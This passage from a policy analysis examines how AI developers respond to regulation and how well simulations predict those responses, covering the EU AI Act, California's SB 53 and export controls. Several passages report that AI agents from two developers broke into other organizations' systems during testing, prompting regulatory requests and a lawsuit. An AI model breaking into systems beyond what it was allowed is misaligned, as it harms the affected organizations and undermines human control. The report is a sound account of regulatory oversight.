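Other studies check only whether simulated behavior is plausible. Le and colleagues cite a review in which 15 of 35 studies of such agents relied on subjective plausibility alone. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 firms deciding whether to use AI, and found that 84% used it when they could buy insurance, compared with 75% when they could not. They went beyond subjective judgment by comparing the simulated behavior with economic theory and known patterns of technology adoption, but they did not compare it with a later outcome. One of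 their checks confirms that firms consider only three of four AI suppliers, but the program guarantees this result by never showing them more than three.

### What comes from real developers

| Model | Based on real developers | What its authors claim |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No data | It may help in planning and regulating AI development |
| Han and colleagues | No data; they say data on the race are hard to get | It helps policymakers judge when rules are useful |
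| Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | News stories as motivation, but no payoffs | Media can encourage safety under some conditions |
| Laufer and colleagues | The division between creators and specialists, but no payoffs | Weak rules for specialists alone can reduce safety |
| Dave and colleagues | Some differences between open and closed developers | It produces hypotheses to test |
| Buscemi and colleagues | Only what the language models learned in training | It offers guidance for regulation, but needs testing |

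Some of these claims don't need data, because one consistent example is enough to show that a weak rule can backfire. But to show that a particular law will backfire, a modeler would need the developers' actual costs and payoffs. Borenstein and Bushnell could calculate the running costs of California's power stations from fuel prices and engineering data, but Dave and colleagues point out that outsiders can't observe how AI developers divide their research budgets.

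In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) call for better ways to connect such theories with real-world data. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) recommends using simulations to support decision-makers in early planning, never to replace them.

### A compute threshold and a missing option

Better data would not correct a model that leaves out the developer's best option. Rules based on computing power are an example. The EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, and the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed the US one. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), regulators like this measure because developers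 can estimate it before training and outsiders may be able to verify it, but regulators should not use it alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model above the threshold is worth 100 to its developer and one just below it is worth 90. Complying with the rule costs 20. A developer that ignores the rule has a 50% chance of paying a fine of 60.

| Developer's choice | Calculation | Payoff |
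|---|---|---|
| Comply | 100 − 20 | 80 |
| Ignore the rule | 100 − 0.5 × 60 | 70 |
| Stay just below the threshold | 90 | 90 |

If the action set contains only the first two choices, the simulation predicts that the developer will comply. With the third choice added, it predicts that the developer will instead stay below the threshold by training a smaller model. If the smaller model is worth less than 80, the simulation again predicts compliance, because the developer would lose more by staying below the threshold than by complying. At a value of 75, for example, the developer complies and earns 80.

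A higher fine makes no difference. A fine of 600 lowers the expected payoff of ignoring the rule to −200, but staying below the threshold still has a higher payoff than complying. Letting the simulated AI developers learn or copy each other wouldn't help either. The simulated bidders in Germany's wind auctions could learn, but that model left out a clause that real wind developers used.

The third choice is realistic. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, lists splitting systems into modules to avoid regulatory thresholds as one way firms adapt to rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several technical methods: training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, building on an existing model, or using more computing power when the model answers questions instead of when it trains.

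Whether the rule has failed depends on how dangerous the smaller model is, which the payoff of 90 doesn't measure. The threshold has achieved some of its purpose if the model is less dangerous, but if the developer has used one of these methods to preserve the dangerous abilities, the same risk is now outside the rule.

When a language model plays the developer, just mentioning an option in the prompt can affect how often the model chooses it. Le and colleagues replayed 121 cases in which one agent had accepted another's proposal. Agents chose the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% after hearing the full argument for it, and 40.5% when the prompt only listed it as available. A modeler who adds "stay below the threshold" to the prompt may therefore make that choice more common regardless of its payoff.

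The release of a new AI model can also change which rules a regulator chooses, even if nobody uses the model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, studied markets in which language models bargain on people's behalf and a regulator picks the fairest rules. In their main example, one side, Alice, would use a newly released model under the existing rules, which would make the outcome less fair. The regulator therefore switches to other rules, under which nobody uses the new model. Alice's payoff rises from 0.49 to 0.52, and the other side's falls from 0.50 to 0.46. The example draws on a dataset of 587,000 decisions by 13 language models, which Shapira and colleagues describe as controlled evidence and not a measurement of real markets.

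The same thing can happen with the compute threshold. A regulator who expects developers to stay just below it might simplify the rule to prevent this, cutting the cost of compliance from 20 to 5. Developers would then comply and earn 95, and none would stay below the threshold.

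## How AI developers have responded to rules so far

AI developers have mostly complied with the first rules written for them, at least formally. Most of the large Western developers signed the European Union's code of practice, and OpenAI held back a model when the US government asked it to. But compliance has often been late or minimal, and the clearest case of a company redesigning a product to escape a rule is Nvidia, a chip supplier. No simulation appears to have predicted any of these responses. The available predictions come from officials, lawyers, journalists and the companies themselves.

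### Signing Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires all companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The industry also had a say. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

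OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three chapters of the code. Meta refused, complaining that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the law (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in an earlier version. Eight little-known organizations, none of them a large developer, are no longer listed, and one new name was added. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other well-known Chinese developers are in neither version.

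A signature is a weak measure of behavior, because a company can sign and do little, or refuse to sign and still obey the law. The training-data summaries are a better measure because anyone can look for them and read them.

### A year of missing summaries

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries that used the European Commission's official template. They found five, none from a major provider, more than five months after the duty to publish summaries began. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027, but several major providers had since released updated models. Tech Policy Press named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that had not published a summary.

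| Date | Summaries found | Large developers included |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | None |
| Mid-2026 | For 11 models, from 7 providers | Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | Also Anthropic, Mistral and xAI |

The middle row comes from a dataset Maynard keeps, and the last row comes from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Two of the researchers behind the January count work at the lab, so the first and last rows are the most comparable. Meta had filed a summary despite refusing to sign the code.

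The timing suggests that large developers responded more to approaching enforcement than to the legal duty itself. A model in which firms weigh the cost of complying against the expected fine would have predicted this fairly well, while one in which they obey from the day a rule applies would have been off by most of a year.

The summaries were poor. The lab graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. It thinks another 20 models should have had summaries. Under the template, companies should name the websites they crawled for data, but none named specific sites. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the lab says one summary might legally cover both. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

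The lab describes this as an attempt to "box-tick" instead of complying. The lab's grades reflect its own reading of the law, and the Commission may accept less. But the missing website names are a plain omission, however the rest is graded.

### The first enforcement requests

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's annual turnover. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Two days before the powers began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's account of how its practices matched the code.

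The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Virkkunen told the news outlet Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. These included companies that hadn't published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions.

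OpenAI and Anthropic faced closer attention because their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during testing that summer. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and that the Commission therefore can't regulate testing at all. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and what they had changed afterwards.

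It is too early to say whether these requests will change what developers do. The same newsletter describes an open letter urging the EU to follow them with evaluations, removals from the market and fines, which would test how far companies will go to avoid a penalty.

### California's law and New York's

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. All developers of the most advanced models must publish a report when they release such a model, according to the National Law Review.

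Much of what SB 53 requires was already normal practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that developers who publish the required information in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, would count as complying. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier. High compliance with SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed what developers do. Forecasters of the sulfur dioxide market had the same difficulty when power companies switched to cleaner coal for reasons unrelated to the regulation.

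SB 53 also lets each developer write part of the rule it must follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

The first dispute arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that its own framework called for on models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The company had explained what it meant in the model's safety report.

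For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover under the EU AI Act would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. A simulation that included only fines would predict that large developers put far less effort into complying with SB 53. But a company that breaks its published promises may also face pressure from customers and investors, as well as other lawsuits.

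California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the summer's break-ins. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

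New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, so there is no compliance to measure yet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) groups the act with SB 53 and the European code as rules that require private reports to regulators. Because the reports are private, outsiders will find it hard to check predictions about them.

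### The US order that was voluntary

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. The James Madison Institute points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been giving government testers early access since 2024.

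Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from the public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says Amazon had apparently reported a way around the models' safeguards, and criticizes the decision as arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

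OpenAI responded on 26 June. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave the model only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Conner had argued earlier, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. The piece was published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. The timing makes Conner's inference plausible, but OpenAI was already working with the government, and nobody knows whether it would have agreed to the same request without the export controls.

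PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry longed for the regulation they had faced under President Biden. The administration has not published the finished framework, and Tech Policy Press lists what makes a model "covered" among the open questions. Developers can't design a model to stay just below a threshold they don't know, so keeping the test secret makes the rules harder to avoid and developers' responses harder to simulate.

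### Chips designed to fit the export limits

Chip suppliers knew the threshold for export restrictions. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached set limits on both computing speed and the rate of data transfer between chips. The transfer limit was 600 gigabytes per second, the rate of Nvidia's A100. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second.

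A year later the government dropped the transfer rate from the test and set stricter limits on computing performance. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with much less computing power but fast memory, which is valuable for running AI models. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 too.

Nvidia's response shows how quickly a company can adapt when a rule depends on a published number that its engineers can easily change. It doesn't show that AI developers will do the same, because Nvidia is their supplier and faced different rules. A simulation that gave Nvidia only two options, selling the A100 or ending sales to China, would have left out what it actually did. There is no clear public case of a developer training a smaller model to stay below the EU's computing threshold, the response in the previous section's example. Such a case would be hard to spot,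 because a developer can have many reasons to train a smaller model.

### Predictions set against events

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that complying would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring. The estimate did not cover the duties that legislators later added for general-purpose models.

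Company warnings were vaguer. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with its AI Act, but said within days that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In August 2024, OpenAI argued that California's SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

Journalists and lawyers made other predictions. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned in June that the voluntary US order "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". An article in Just Security on 8 June predicted that the courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a legal basis.

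| Prediction | Date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A typical high-risk system will cost €6,000–7,000 to make compliant | 2021 | Cannot yet be scored, because the EU postponed these duties |
| OpenAI will leave the EU if it can't comply | May 2023 | The condition was not met; OpenAI stayed and signed the code |
| SB 1047 will drive talent out of California | August 2024 | Cannot be scored, because the governor vetoed the bill |
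| Signatories of the EU code will face less scrutiny | August 2025 | Mixed |
| Signatories will face smaller fines | August 2025 | Cannot yet be scored |
| The US order could become compulsory in practice | June 2026 | Largely correct |
| Courts will immediately frustrate permits without a legal basis | 8 June 2026 | Not borne out so far, but the government took another route |

The prediction about scrutiny is hard to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both received formal requests even though they had signed the code. But Virkkunen said the Commission had left some providers out of the first security requests because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission would probably have asked about the break-ins whether or not the companies had signed.

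Ropes & Gray's warning has proved the most accurate. The firm said that reviews before release could become expected even though the order disclaimed any licensing power. This is a weaker forecast than it looks in hindsight, because the firm said only "could", gave no probability, and would not have been wrong if nothing had happened.

The prediction about the courts failed partly because the government used export controls, an existing legal power, instead of setting up a permit scheme. The controls also ended within three weeks, which left courts little time. The Center for American Progress describes a court fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department over a separate matter, but mentions no ruling against the controls.

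None of these predictions covers how many developers would respond in a certain way, and only the cost estimate includes a number. Several are conditional threats by companies with a stake in the outcome. A company may be sincere, but it has reason to make such a threat even if it would never carry it out.

### Six kinds of response

| Response | Clearest example |
|---|---|
| Comply | Large developers sign the EU code; OpenAI describes how its practices match it |
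| Comply on paper | Training-data summaries that name no crawled websites |
| Redesign to avoid the rule | Nvidia's A800 and H20 |
| Delay or withhold a product | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 |
| Litigate | xAI sues to block a California law on disclosing training data |
| Lobby to change the rule | Companies ask the EU to "stop the clock" |

Some companies have responded in several ways at once. xAI signed one chapter of the EU code, published a training-data summary that discloses little, and sued over the California disclosure law in December 2025. A simulation in which each firm either complies or doesn't could not represent this mix of responses.

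The table omits Anthropic's withdrawal of its models because the government forced it. OpenAI's delay was closer to a choice, although the company had little reason to refuse.

Lobbying seems to have had some effect. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that 40 large businesses had signed the "Stop the Clock" petition by July 2025. The EU later postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, gives the new dates. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on time. The petition is unlikely to be the only reason for the delay, since the technical standards companies needed were also late.

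Developers do not always lobby for weaker rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026, after a break-in by its agents, OpenAI argued that California should go beyond reporting requirements. This could reflect real concern about safety, but it could also reflect a competitive motive, since stricter rules can burden smaller rivals more than a large company that already has a compliance department. A model in which rules only impose costs on every firm would leave out the competitive motive.

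### How AI developers differ from power companies and traders

AI developers have had far more ways to respond to rules than traders facing a new tick size. They have been late with their summaries, helped shape the code that governs them, and disputed the meaning of a framework that one of them wrote.

| | Firms in the earlier markets | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | From 5 large private generators in California to the owners of about 12,000 plants in the EU carbon market | Three US companies with a clear lead, and perhaps a dozen others |
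| Cost data | Engineers could estimate a power station's running cost from fuel prices | Outsiders can't see how companies divide their budgets |
| Repeated decisions | Power companies bid every day | Companies decide once whether to sign a code, and a few times a year how to release a model |
| Speed of product change | A scrubber takes two to three years to contract and build | OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 in under five months |
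| Influence over the rule | Firms could lobby, but an auction's rules were then fixed for each round | Developers help design codes and write their own frameworks |

A model can fit well even when there are few firms, as the Cournot model did for California's electricity prices with five large private generators. Those companies sold the same product and made similar decisions in thousands of separate hours, so one unusual decision hardly affected the average. By contrast, only a handful of AI developers decide whether to sign a code, so Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature are a large part of the result.

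A modeler might infer some missing costs from behavior, as economists do in merger simulations, but would need many observations of the same choice. The training-data summaries come closest to meeting this requirement, because providers have to make the decision again for each new model, and researchers can count and grade the results. Providers decided only once whether to sign the code, and the episode with export controls may never recur in the same form.

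A simulation's calibration goes out of date quickly when products change fast. Lawmakers drafted the AI Act over about three years and had to revise it heavily when general-purpose models arrived. An AI model on the market before August 2025 doesn't need a training-data summary until August 2027, and its provider may have replaced it several times by then. Power companies' costs could also change suddenly, as they did in California in 2000, but their power stations stayed the same.

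The largest difference is probably that AI developers have influence over the text of the rules. The simulations of share taxes and wind auctions took the rule as given and predicted what firms would do, which is a reasonable simplification when a regulator fixes the rule first. A simulation of SB 53 would need to let the developer choose both the wording of its promises and whether to keep them.
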